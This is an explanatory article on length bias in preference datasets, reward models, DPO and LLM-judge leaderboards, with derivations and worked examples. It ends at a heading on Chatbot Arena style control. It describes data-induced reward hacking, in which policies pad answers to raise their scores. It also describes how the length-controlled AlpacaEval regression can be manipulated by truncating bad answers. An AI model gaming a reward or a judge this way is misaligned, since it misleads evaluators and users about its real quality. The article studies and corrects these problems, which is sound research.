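# Spurious correlations in preference datasets: finding length bias in the labels and cleaning it out

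## How preference data trains and judges language models

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model is fluent but not much use as an assistant. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, completes the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then continues with governors, executive orders and facts about the Gregorian calendar. Developers turn such a model into an assistant during post-training. They train it to imitate example answers and reward it for solutions that a program can check, as in mathematics. They use preference tuning for qualities that neither method captures well, such as tone, clarity and how much detail an answer should give.

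Preference tuning uses preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label that records which response somebody preferred. The preferred response is called the chosen response, and the other is called the rejected response.

### Where the labels come from

Paid annotators supplied many of the early labels. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers bought comparisons from Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and gave it written instructions and about 100 worked examples. The task was hard to define precisely, and when the researchers themselves chose among four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They also warned that tuning on such labels rewards a model for exploiting quirks of the labelling process.

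Three years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for later work. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to rank its models' outputs. The training set had about 33,000 prompts, which came from customers and the contractors themselves. Annotators preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues noted that InstructGPT followed the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than "human values" at large.

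In PRISM and COMMUNITY, two datasets used in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026), the person holding the conversation also judges the answers. PRISM yields about 58,000 preference pairs from some 1,400 people. Other datasets use no annotators. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses 100,000 pairs of answers from the StackExchange forums, where the number of upvotes decides which answer counts as chosen. It also uses RLCD, a synthetic dataset whose makers prompt a model once for a good answer and once with an added instruction to be unhelpful, then label the two accordingly. An LLM judge (a language model asked which of two responses is better) is another cheap source of labels. Lambert reports that academic work finds synthetic preference data about as good as human data, while the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive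 advantage.

Annotators often rate their preference on a scale from slight to strong, but developers commonly reduce the rating to a win or loss before training, which discards a lot of information. If one annotator picks the longer answer because the shorter one omits a necessary step, and another picks it because it looks thorough at a glance, the two records are identical.

### From labels to a score

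A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to give a response a numerical score. Developers usually build one from an existing language model by adding a small layer that outputs a single number. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The labels contain no scores, only winners, so fitting the model requires an assumption about how scores give rise to choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

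$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that someone prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as an answer to $x$. The symbol $\sigma$ denotes the logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 for $y_1$ gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change it.

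Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable, which amounts to minimizing this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, $y_w$ the chosen response (the winner), $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser), $\phi$ the adjustable parameters of the reward model, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over pairs. The loss for a pair is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 if it trails by 2. The formula has no term for quality, so any property of the text that helps predict the winner will lower the loss, whether or not it has anything to do with why the response was good.

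### From a score to a policy

The policy is the language model that developers tune to produce responses the reward or the preferences favour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

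$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, answers $x$ with $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two have drifted apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The price is there because a reward model is only trustworthy on text resembling what it was trained on. The problem has an exact solution:

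$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

So ideal tuning multiplies the old probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) tunes the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, by running that solution backwards. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$, which nobody can compute in practice, depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one score from the other. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

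$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity an implicit reward. Each update makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, and training gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. DPO is simpler than training a separate reward model and optimizing the policy against it, but it fits the same labels under the same assumption. With either method, the policy can therefore learn a pattern in the labels that is unrelated to quality.

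### Spurious features and length bias

A spurious feature is a property of responses that predicts the label in the data but does not itself make a response better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a feature as spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and all other features of the response are held fixed. Length bias is a preference for longer responses beyond what their content warrants, and it can occur in labels, reward models or judges.

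A preference for longer responses is length bias only if it goes beyond what their content warrants. Someone who prefers a recipe with quantities to the same recipe without them has shown no length bias, because the quantities make the recipe better as well as longer. Length and quality are confounded because useful content adds to both, so a raw association between length and winning does not measure how much length itself contributed. Lamparth and colleagues concede that their test may classify length as relevant rather than spurious wherever it correlates with the true reward.

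A small example shows how a tilt in the labels becomes a number inside a model. Take 100 preference pairs in which the longer response is the chosen one 60 times. Their length agreement, the share of pairs in which the longer response wins, is 60%, where 50% would mean no imbalance. Let the reward model receive one fact only, namely which response is longer, and let it give the longer response a score of $w$ and the shorter a score of 0. The loss over all the pairs is

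$$-60\,\ln\sigma(w)-40\,\ln\big(1-\sigma(w)\big)$$

which is smallest where $\sigma(w)=0.6$, that is, at $w=\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$. Ten thousand pairs with the same length agreement would give the same weight, only with less uncertainty about it.

The calculation covers DPO as well. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse log-linear policies, in which the probability of a response is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. For these, DPO reduces to logistic regression on the differences between chosen and rejected features, which is just the fit above. (Their approximation for small score differences puts the weight at twice the mean feature difference over the mean squared difference: here $2\times0.2/1=0.40$, very close to the exact answer.)

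A policy tuned on that score can raise its reward by padding its responses. If every pair differed by 100 words and the score rises linearly with length, each extra 100 words adds about 0.41. Adding 300 empty words to a response then raises its reward by about 1.22, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the padded version will beat the original 77% of the time. This prediction is an extrapolation, since no pair in the data differed by 300 words.

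The exact solution also gives the size of the effect on the policy. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce two equally good responses, one of them 100 words longer. After ideal tuning, the odds in favour of the longer one are $\exp(0.41/\beta)$, or $1.5^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, the policy produces it 60% of the time, which matches the labels. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds are about 58 to 1 and the share rises to 98%, even though the labels still favour the longer response only 60% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, since multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by it. Small values of $\beta$ are common, though. Singhal and colleagues used 0.04 and Lamparth and colleagues used 0.02.

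The example is artificial in that its reward model used only length. A real reward model processes the whole text, which matters for confounding. Moya and colleagues identify two ways a spurious feature can gain weight. The first is mean bias, in which chosen responses have more of the feature on average, as with the 60 longer winners. The second is leakage, in which the feature correlates with something that does make responses better and receives some of the weight that belongs to quality. They prove that either condition is generically enough to leave a nonzero weight on the feature.

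If annotators judged on content alone, following the Bradley-Terry model, and the reward model measured content without error, logistic regression would give length a weight of zero. This would be true however closely length and quality were correlated, because length would add no information. Actual reward models measure quality imperfectly, so length can get weight as a proxy for some of the quality they fail to measure, even if annotators ignored length.

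### Three claims that need separate evidence

"Preference tuning has a length bias" can mean that the labels favour length, that the reward model favours length, or that the policy writes longer responses. Researchers measure the labels' bias by length agreement in the dataset. They usually measure the reward model's bias by how its scores change with length over an audit distribution, the fixed set of prompts and responses used for the measurement. They can measure the policy's bias only from the responses it generates.

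Singhal and colleagues measured all of them on WebGPT, a dataset of long-form answers with human labels, using 7-billion-parameter Llama models that are now several generations old. Length agreement was 55.7%, a slight preference for longer answers. Yet the correlation between the reward model's score and length averaged 0.72 among responses to the same prompt, and PPO increased the average output from 100 tokens to 230. To separate other gains from the effect of length, they sorted outputs into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after tuning within each band. On WebGPT only 2% of the rise in reward remained, so nearly all of it came from longer outputs, much as in the worked example. The share remaining was 27% on RLCD and 53% on the StackExchange data, where outputs were already near the length limit.

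None of the three claims implies the next. Labels can be biased towards length while a reward model that measures content well is not. A reward model can favour length while the policy's answers stay short, if $\beta$ is high enough to keep the policy close to the reference model. A policy may write longer answers because its earlier ones left things out, in which case the extra length is not a fault. Length bias can also distort evaluation, because developers compare finished policies by asking people or LLM judges which output is better, and a judge that favours length will rate padding as an improvement.

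Researchers disagree about where length bias comes from and how much of it is a defect. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) takes a data-centric view of spurious features in general. It attributes the bias to the distribution of the training pairs, so collecting more of the same pairs does not remove it, but changing them can. Another view is that training creates most of the bias by turning a weak regularity into a strong rule. Verhoeven and colleagues' finding that reward models overgeneralize simple correlates of preference, including length, to pairs outside their training data could be cited in support. A third view is that length is partly a sign of quality, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may be more informative. On this view, removing every effect of length would also remove something annotators had good reason to want.

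## The case that the bias lies in the labels

On the data-centric view, a length-biased reward model is working as designed, because its loss function trains it to fit the labels. In the example of 100 pairs in which the longer response won 60 times, the best-fitting reward model gave the longer response a lead of 0.41. That lead lowered the average loss from 0.693 to 0.673, so a model that ignored length would have fitted the labels worse. On this view, better optimization or a larger model would only reproduce the length bias in the labels more exactly, so developers who want a different result have to change the labels or the response pairs.

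Deng and Yang (2024) called the problem data-induced reward hacking. Reward hacking ordinarily means that a policy scores well without doing the intended task. In Deng and Yang's account, the loophole is already in the preference data, because an irrelevant property, in this case length, correlates with the label. A model that learns this correlation optimizes length instead of improving the text.

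The idea is older than preference tuning. Gururangan and colleagues in 2018, and McCoy and colleagues in 2019, studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *Subliminal Preference Transfer in LLMs* recounts that models could succeed at this task by using lexical cues, without reasoning about meaning. For example, crowd workers asked to write a contradicting sentence often used a negation, so a classifier could guess "contradiction" from the word "not". Researchers call such regularities annotation artifacts. Preference labels are arguably more exposed to them, because logic at least partly determines whether two sentences contradict each other, while there is no reference to check for which of two helpful answers is better.

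Yeh and co-authors brought this concern to alignment in a paper on data-centric alignment, which argued that reliable alignment depends on data quality. Yeh and Li (2025) then defined cleaning formally in *Clean First, Align Later*. They treat a preference dataset as a sample from a mixture, $(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+ + \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_-$. Pairs from $\mathbb{P}_+$ have good prompts and reliable labels, while pairs from $\mathbb{P}_-$ have poor texts, unreliable labels, or both. Cleaning means removing or correcting the pairs from $\mathbb{P}_-$ until only pairs from $\mathbb{P}_+$ are left.

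That definition covers only bad pairs, but a dataset can mislead a model even when every label is right, if the better answers happen to be the longer ones.

### How uneven the labels are

MultiPref is one of the few public preference datasets that record which annotator made each judgment. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, used 30,847 of its judgments on 10,461 comparisons, with four of 227 annotators judging each comparison. When one response has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, it wins about 73% of the time (log-odds of 0.99). This figure excludes ties, which Ferrara and colleagues removed. Four judgments per comparison would make nearly 42,000, so roughly a quarter must have been ties. The 73% also excludes pairs of similar length, so it is not comparable with the length agreement of 55.7% over all pairs in WebGPT.

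Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared the average number of words in chosen and rejected responses across four other collections:

| Dataset | Pairs | Who chose | Words, chosen | Words, rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-Preference (a merger of open datasets) | 700,000 | Mixed | 167 | 140 | +19% |
| LMSYS-Arena (users comparing two chatbots) | 49,865 | Humans | 192 | 160 | +20% |
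| AlpacaEval (a benchmark of model outputs) | 169,927 | GPT-4 | 325 | 239 | +36% |
| UltraFeedback | 61,135 | GPT-4 | 198 | 175 | +13% |

All four collections date from 2023 or 2024, though researchers still build on them. The bias runs in the same direction in all four, but its size varies a good deal. Of the two datasets that GPT-4 labelled, UltraFeedback has the smallest imbalance of the four and AlpacaEval the largest. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated each response on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the response with the higher average won. For AlpacaEval, it just picked the better response. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the separate ratings explain UltraFeedback's smaller imbalance. If so, changing how labels are collected might reduce the bias. But the responses differ too. AlpacaEval compares answers from 258 models with GPT-4's own, and if the weaker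 models also write shorter answers, some of the 36% is not due to the judge.

These figures cannot show how much of the imbalance is bias. Ferrara and colleagues prove a version of this for a model in which an annotator's score for a response is its true reward plus a personal bonus if the response has some declared attribute, such as being long. If every annotator's bonus falls by some constant and the true reward of every long response rises by the same constant, the predicted votes don't change. The votes therefore determine how biased each annotator is relative to the others, but they cannot separate a preference for length that all annotators share from a real advantage of long answers. When the researchers estimated the shared bonus while tuning the policy, they got values between 0.69 and 0.81, below the raw 0.99, but the votes alone cannot confirm these estimates.

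### Biases that researchers planted

Zhang and colleagues put a known amount of bias toward bold text and lists into preference labels. They started from 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs with a clear difference in rating and deleted every example that contained the pattern under study. To make the biased pairs, they took responses that contained the pattern, produced a copy of each without it, and labelled the original as chosen. They then trained a reward model for one pass over the mixture, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. They tested it on 200 pairs per pattern, identical apart from the formatting. An unbiased model should score the formatted version higher 50% of the time.

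| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

On a base of 71,600 pairs, 0.70% is about 500 pairs. With 200 test pairs, the standard error is around 3.5 percentage points, so most of the single steps in the table could be noise, as could part of the baseline's apparent preference for bold. The jumps from 51.0% to 71.5% for lists and from 66.0% to 88.0% for bold are too large to be noise. The bias also carried over to policies. Zhang and colleagues used the biased reward models to rank a policy's own responses, and DPO on those rankings made bold text and lists even more common.

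This is good evidence that labels can cause a bias, but the figure of "less than 1%" is easy to misread. By the approximation from the single-feature example, a feature's contribution to the score is about twice its mean difference divided by its mean squared difference. If a fraction $f$ of the pairs differ in bold text, and the bold response is always preferred, both quantities equal $f$ and their ratio is 1 whatever $f$ is. The contribution therefore depends on how one-sided the labels are among the pairs that differ in the feature. Zhang and colleagues had deleted the pairs that might have offset the planted ones, so these labels were nearly all one-sided. (The planted pairs' share still mattered somewhat, presumably because one pass over a few hundred pairs allows only a few updates.) Almost every pair in a real dataset differs in length, however, so the effect of five hundred pairs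 with one-sided length labels could be offset by some 71,000 others, and this experiment doesn't show that the five hundred would still produce a bias.

Ferrara and colleagues introduced a bias into preference labels and measured its effect on the trained policy. They took prompts and response pairs from UltraFeedback and signed each response with a first name that signals a gender and a race. Sixty simulated annotators then voted, with a built-in preference for some names that averaged about 1.0 in log-odds. The reference policy signed with each group of names about equally often. After DPO, a 0.5-billion-parameter model put a probability of 0.964 on woman-coded names and 0.991 on black-coded names, and an 8-billion-parameter model reached 0.967 and 0.986. Quality cannot explain the result, because a signature adds nothing to an answer.

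The final probabilities are much more extreme than the votes. In pairs that differed only in the name, the side with the favoured race-coded name won 67% of the time (log-odds of 0.70), but the smaller model's final probability for that side was 99%. Some gap is expected, because ideal tuning amplifies a preference by $1/\beta$. The labels determined the direction of the change, and the training settings strongly affected its size.

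The policy follows the labels less closely when they come from the real MultiPref annotators. These annotators favoured responses with Markdown formatting almost exactly as much as long ones, with log-odds of 0.98 and 0.99. DPO lengthened the smaller model's answers by a third, from 289 tokens to 385, and the larger model's from 310 to 378. The share of answers with Markdown barely changed, rising from 58.3% to 61.8% in the smaller model, which is within the noise, and from 56.0% to 56.7% in the larger. A purely data-centric account does not explain why two equally strong preferences in the same labels had quite different effects.

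The evidence from published reward models is similarly mixed. FsfairX, a reward model trained on the RLHFlow data, fits the account very well. In that dataset, chosen responses have more bold text, lists, links and affirmative phrasing than rejected ones, and slightly fewer emojis and exclamation marks. When Zhang and colleagues tested the model on pairs that differed in only one of these patterns, its preference went in the same direction as the data for all six. Zephyr, a DPO model trained on UltraFeedback, matches the direction of its training data for only two of the six patterns, links and affirmative phrasing, although Zhang and colleagues describe its biases as consistent with that data. It prefers the version with exclamation marks 72% of the time, even though they are rarer in the chosen responses, and it is indifferent to lists, which show the largest imbalance of the six.

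Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, tested more broadly how the data affects models. They tuned models with three methods, including DPO, on synthetic data with either weak (10%) or strong (90%) spurious correlations. The tasks included mathematical reasoning and constrained instruction-following. The stronger correlation often, but not always, made the models worse.

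### Why more of the same data does not help

Moya and colleagues prove that a spurious pattern can persist in a log-linear policy trained with DPO, no matter how much data is used.

For each pair, let $\Delta\phi$ be the list of feature differences, chosen minus rejected: so much more quality, so many more words. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the weights that training has added to those of the reference policy. The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

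$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi)\big)\,\Delta\phi$$

Near the reference policy the weights are small, so $\sigma(z)\approx\tfrac12+\tfrac z4$. Substituting this and averaging over all pairs gives

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu+\frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\,\tilde\theta,\qquad \mu=\mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi],\quad \Sigma=\mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top]$$

Here $\mu$ holds the mean differences between chosen and rejected responses. The second-moment matrix $\Sigma$ holds the mean squares of the differences on its diagonal and their mean products elsewhere. Training settles where the average gradient is zero:

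$$\tilde\theta^\star\approx\frac{2}{\beta}\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

The number of pairs does not appear in this formula. With a larger sample from the same source, the estimates of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ become more precise, and the weights converge on $\tilde\theta^\star$, including any length component it has.

Random labelling mistakes shrink the weights on quality and length by the same proportion. Flipping a label reverses the sign of $\Delta\phi$, which leaves $\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$ unchanged. If annotators mislabel a random 10% of pairs, $\mu$ shrinks to 80% of its size and $\Sigma$ stays the same, so both weights shrink by a fifth. Mistakes have to depend on length to shift the balance towards it, so a cleaning method that finds wrong labels in general may do little about length bias.

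Moya and colleagues divide the error in use into two parts. The first comes from estimating the weights on a finite sample and vanishes as data accumulates. The second comes from a change between training and use in how the spurious feature relates to quality, and more data does not remove it. A weight on length would do no harm if that relationship never changed, but a policy that has learned to pad its answers changes it, since its extra words no longer come with extra content.

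Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, describe the same work and its experiments more plainly. In one experiment, a small neural network learned to rank items from a scrambled mixture of causal and spurious features. When the researchers reversed the correlation between the spurious features and quality, accuracy fell to about 25%, half of what guessing would achieve, whether the network had trained on 2,000 pairs or 128,000. In another experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct learned to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better, while irrelevant details such as lobby size correlated with value at 0.99 in the training data. The tuned model chose correctly 92% of the time on similar data, 74% once the researchers removed the correlation, and 64% once they reversed it.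 Both tests are artificial, and a correlation of 0.99 is far stronger than anything the length figures above suggest.

### A worked case with quality and length

Take two features, quality and length, each scaled so that its mean squared difference is 1. Chosen responses exceed rejected ones by 0.5 in quality and 0.2 in length on average, and the mean product of the two differences is 0.3, because better answers tend to be longer. Then

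$$\Sigma^{-1}\mu=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.3\\0.3&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.2\end{pmatrix}=\frac{1}{0.91}\begin{pmatrix}0.5-0.06\\0.2-0.15\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.48\\0.05\end{pmatrix}$$

Length gets about a ninth of the weight that quality gets, much less than the two fifths you would expect from the mean differences alone (0.2 against 0.5).

If someone balances the data so that chosen and rejected responses are equally long on average, and nothing else changes, the 0.2 becomes 0 and the solution becomes 0.55 for quality and −0.16 for length. The model now penalizes length because longer responses are still better on average in this dataset, so equal average lengths mean that they lose more often than their quality warrants. The negative weight accounts for those losses. Real balancing would change the other numbers too, but the example shows why equal average length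 is the wrong target whenever length and quality are correlated. Here the length weight is zero when the mean length difference is $0.3\times0.5=0.15$.

Moya and colleagues say a spurious feature gains weight by two routes, and both appear in these numbers. Their formula splits the length weight of 0.05 into +0.22 from the mean difference and −0.16 from the correlation with quality. They describe the second route as weight leaking from quality into length, but with a positive correlation and these features it reduces the length weight. "Leakage" is accurate only in that the correlation can leave a nonzero weight, of either sign, after someone has removed the mean difference. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation in its own method, which cancels the mean difference in style between factually right and wrong answers. Style can still gain weight by the second route where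 style and fact are correlated across pairs.

The exact figures are best treated as rough, because the arithmetic rests on several assumptions. The policy must be log-linear in a fixed set of features, the data must be unlimited, and the features must be distinct enough for $\Sigma$ to have an inverse. The scores must also stay small, since the approximation to $\sigma$ is off by less than 0.02 for score differences up to 1 but by as much as 0.12 at 2. In the worked case, one unit of quality adds $2\times0.48=0.97$ to the score, which is already near the end of the range where the approximation is accurate. In some of Moya and colleagues' simulations, the scores left that range and the simple formula underestimated the spurious weights.

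### Would a model that measured quality fully need length?

Length would get no weight if annotators followed the Bradley-Terry model and scored each response by its quality alone. The mean difference in any feature between chosen and rejected responses would then be approximately half the mean product of that feature's difference and the quality difference. In the example, this gives mean differences of 0.5 for quality and 0.15 for length, and solving for the weights gives exactly 0.5 for quality and 0 for length. The annotators' preference for quality therefore explains 0.15 of the 0.2 mean length difference in the worked case, and the remaining 0.05 is length bias.

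This seems to conflict with the theorem, which states that spurious features "generically" receive weight. In mathematics, "generically" allows exceptions so rare that a random choice of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ would never produce one. But labels do not produce $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ at random, and annotators who judge by quality produce exactly this exception. Thornley and colleagues maintain that spurious weights arise even with no misspecified labels, that is, even when a worse response never beats a better one. A Bradley-Terry annotator sometimes picks the worse response, so their claim and the exception can both be true. The theorem matters in practice only to the extent that real datasets depart from the ideal case.

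Labels can be biased because annotators favour length. In that case the data-centric diagnosis is correct, but repairing the labels requires a better judge than the one who made them. A commenter on Thornley and colleagues' post imagined annotators who judge an answer by how good it looks with little effort. If their labels follow only that impression, it is the best predictor of the labels, and a well-fitted model will rely on it almost entirely. The reply in the thread accepted this. More careful judging can reduce the model's reliance on the quick impression, but no dataset can take a model beyond the most careful judgment that went into it.

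Stopping training too early can also leave weight on length. The first update moves the weights in proportion to $\mu$, so length gains 0.15 for every 0.5 that quality gains, even where its final weight should be zero. Later updates remove the length weight. When Moya and colleagues simulated an annotator who used only causal features, the spurious weights rose past their predicted value and then drifted down, but they were still above it after 15,000 steps.

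The most awkward case for the data-centric view is a reward model that measures quality badly. Suppose the annotators still judge by quality alone, with mean differences of 0.5 for quality and 0.15 for length, but the model measures each quality difference with an independent error as large as a typical difference. The error doubles the second moment of measured quality from 1 to 2 and changes nothing else. The weights become proportional to 0.24 for quality and 0.08 for length, so length has a third of the weight of quality, a bigger share than in the worked case with biased labels. The neural-network experiment above resembles this case, since its causal features were noisy measurements of a hidden quality and its spurious features carried extra information about that quality.

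With such a dataset, length bias arises because the model measures quality poorly and quality really is associated with length in the pairs. The labels are correct and the annotators are unbiased, so relabelling cannot weaken the association between quality and length. Adding pairs in which length varies but quality does not would weaken it.

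## Length bias in automated judges and leaderboards

Researchers use preference labels to check judges as well as to train models. They validate an LLM judge by how often it agrees with people, and they score a reward model by how often it rates the chosen response in a benchmark pair above the rejected one. If the chosen response is longer in more than half of those pairs, a preference for length raises the measured accuracy. Length bias in the labels is therefore a problem for evaluation too, because it can hide the same bias in a judge.

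Take an invented test set of 100 pairs with a length agreement of 60%, and four judges:

| Judge | Correct where the chosen response is longer (60 pairs) | Correct where it is shorter (40 pairs) | Accuracy | Average of the two success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 30 | 20 | 50% | 50% |
| Counts words | 60 | 0 | 60% | 50% |
| Judges content only | 42 | 28 | 70% | 70% |
| Judges content but leans towards length | 51 | 20 | 71% | 67.5% |

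The word counter beats the coin by ten points although it ignores what the responses mean. The last row matters more in practice, because a developer who looked only at accuracy would pick the biased judge. Compared with the judge of content, the leaning judge gets nine more pairs right where the chosen response is longer and eight fewer where it is shorter. Averaging each judge's success rates on the two groups puts the judge of content ahead. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports accuracy separately for such groups.

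Recent benchmarks still have the imbalance. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on long answers, the rejected responses are more often short. Many of the chosen responses come from proprietary models and most of the rejected ones from smaller models, so length, origin and quality are correlated. *Long-form RewardBench* defends the preference for longer answers because detail is crucial in long-form writing. That may be right, but LLM judges helped label the data, so any bias they have toward length is now in the labels.

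An obvious remedy is to instruct the judge to ignore length. The judge prompt for MT-Bench, an early chat benchmark, includes this instruction (reproduced in Lambert). But it also includes an instruction to consider the "level of detail", and more detail usually takes more words.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

For each of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with a baseline answer, also by GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the benchmark's designers left length uncontrolled because the people in their data had biases similar to the judge's. This made sense while AlpacaEval was a stand-in for human annotators, but once it became a public leaderboard, developers could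 raise their scores by making models wordier. The baseline model's own win rate rose from 50% to 64.3% when the researchers asked it for as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when they asked it to be concise.

Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For a tested model $m$ and a baseline $b$, which answer instruction $x$ with $z_m$ and $z_b$, the predicted chance that $m$ wins is

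$$\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh(d/s)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)$$

Here $d$ is the length of $z_m$ minus the length of $z_b$, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The model term, $\theta_m-\theta_b$, is the general difference in strength. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is how hard $x$ is for the baseline. In the length term, $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how closely the verdicts on this model follow length. Dividing by $s$ puts length differences on a common scale, and the hyperbolic tangent levels off, so a very large difference counts for little more than a large one.

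To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers set the length difference to zero and average the predictions:

$$\mathrm{winrate}^{\mathrm{LC}}(m,b)=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

Suppose the model term is −0.5, $\phi$ is 0.8, the instruction term is zero, and the tested answer is one standard deviation longer. The length term is then $0.8\times0.76=0.61$, which raises the predicted chance of winning from 38% to 53%.

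The correction changed many models' ranks on the March 2024 leaderboard. A GPT-4 version from June 2023, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters against the baseline's 2,049, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. A Mistral model tuned by the company Snorkel averaged 2,616 characters per answer and fell eight places as its win rate dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. The largest losses were among open models trained with RLHF, which fits the suspicion that their developers had tuned them toward what the judge scored highly.

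The correction narrowed the baseline's range of win rates across the concise and verbose prompts from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It had a much weaker effect on Claude 2.1, whose win rate ranged from 9.2% to 24.4% before the correction and from 18.2% to 30.3% after it. Some of that remaining gap may be deserved, since a model told to be concise can leave out things the user needed.

Dubois and colleagues' main evidence for the correction is that the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built on human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models (bootstrap p-value of 0.07). But the human votes were not corrected for length, and Dubois and colleagues grant that Arena voters may attend to surface features. The higher correlation suggests that the judge favoured length more than the voters did, but it doesn't measure any preference for length that they shared.

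This kind of regression can also be manipulated. If a developer cuts a model's bad answers to a few characters, the fit attributes the losses to shortness and predicts high win rates at equal length. Dubois and colleagues did this with GPT-4 outputs and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a small penalty on $\phi$, which makes the fit attribute poor results to the model term first, reduced the manipulated win rate to 12.2%. A simpler correction averages the win rate on instructions where the model's answer is longer with the win rate on those where it is shorter, as in the last column of the invented table. Under this correction, the same manipulation gained 40.8 points.

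### Style control in Chatbot Arena

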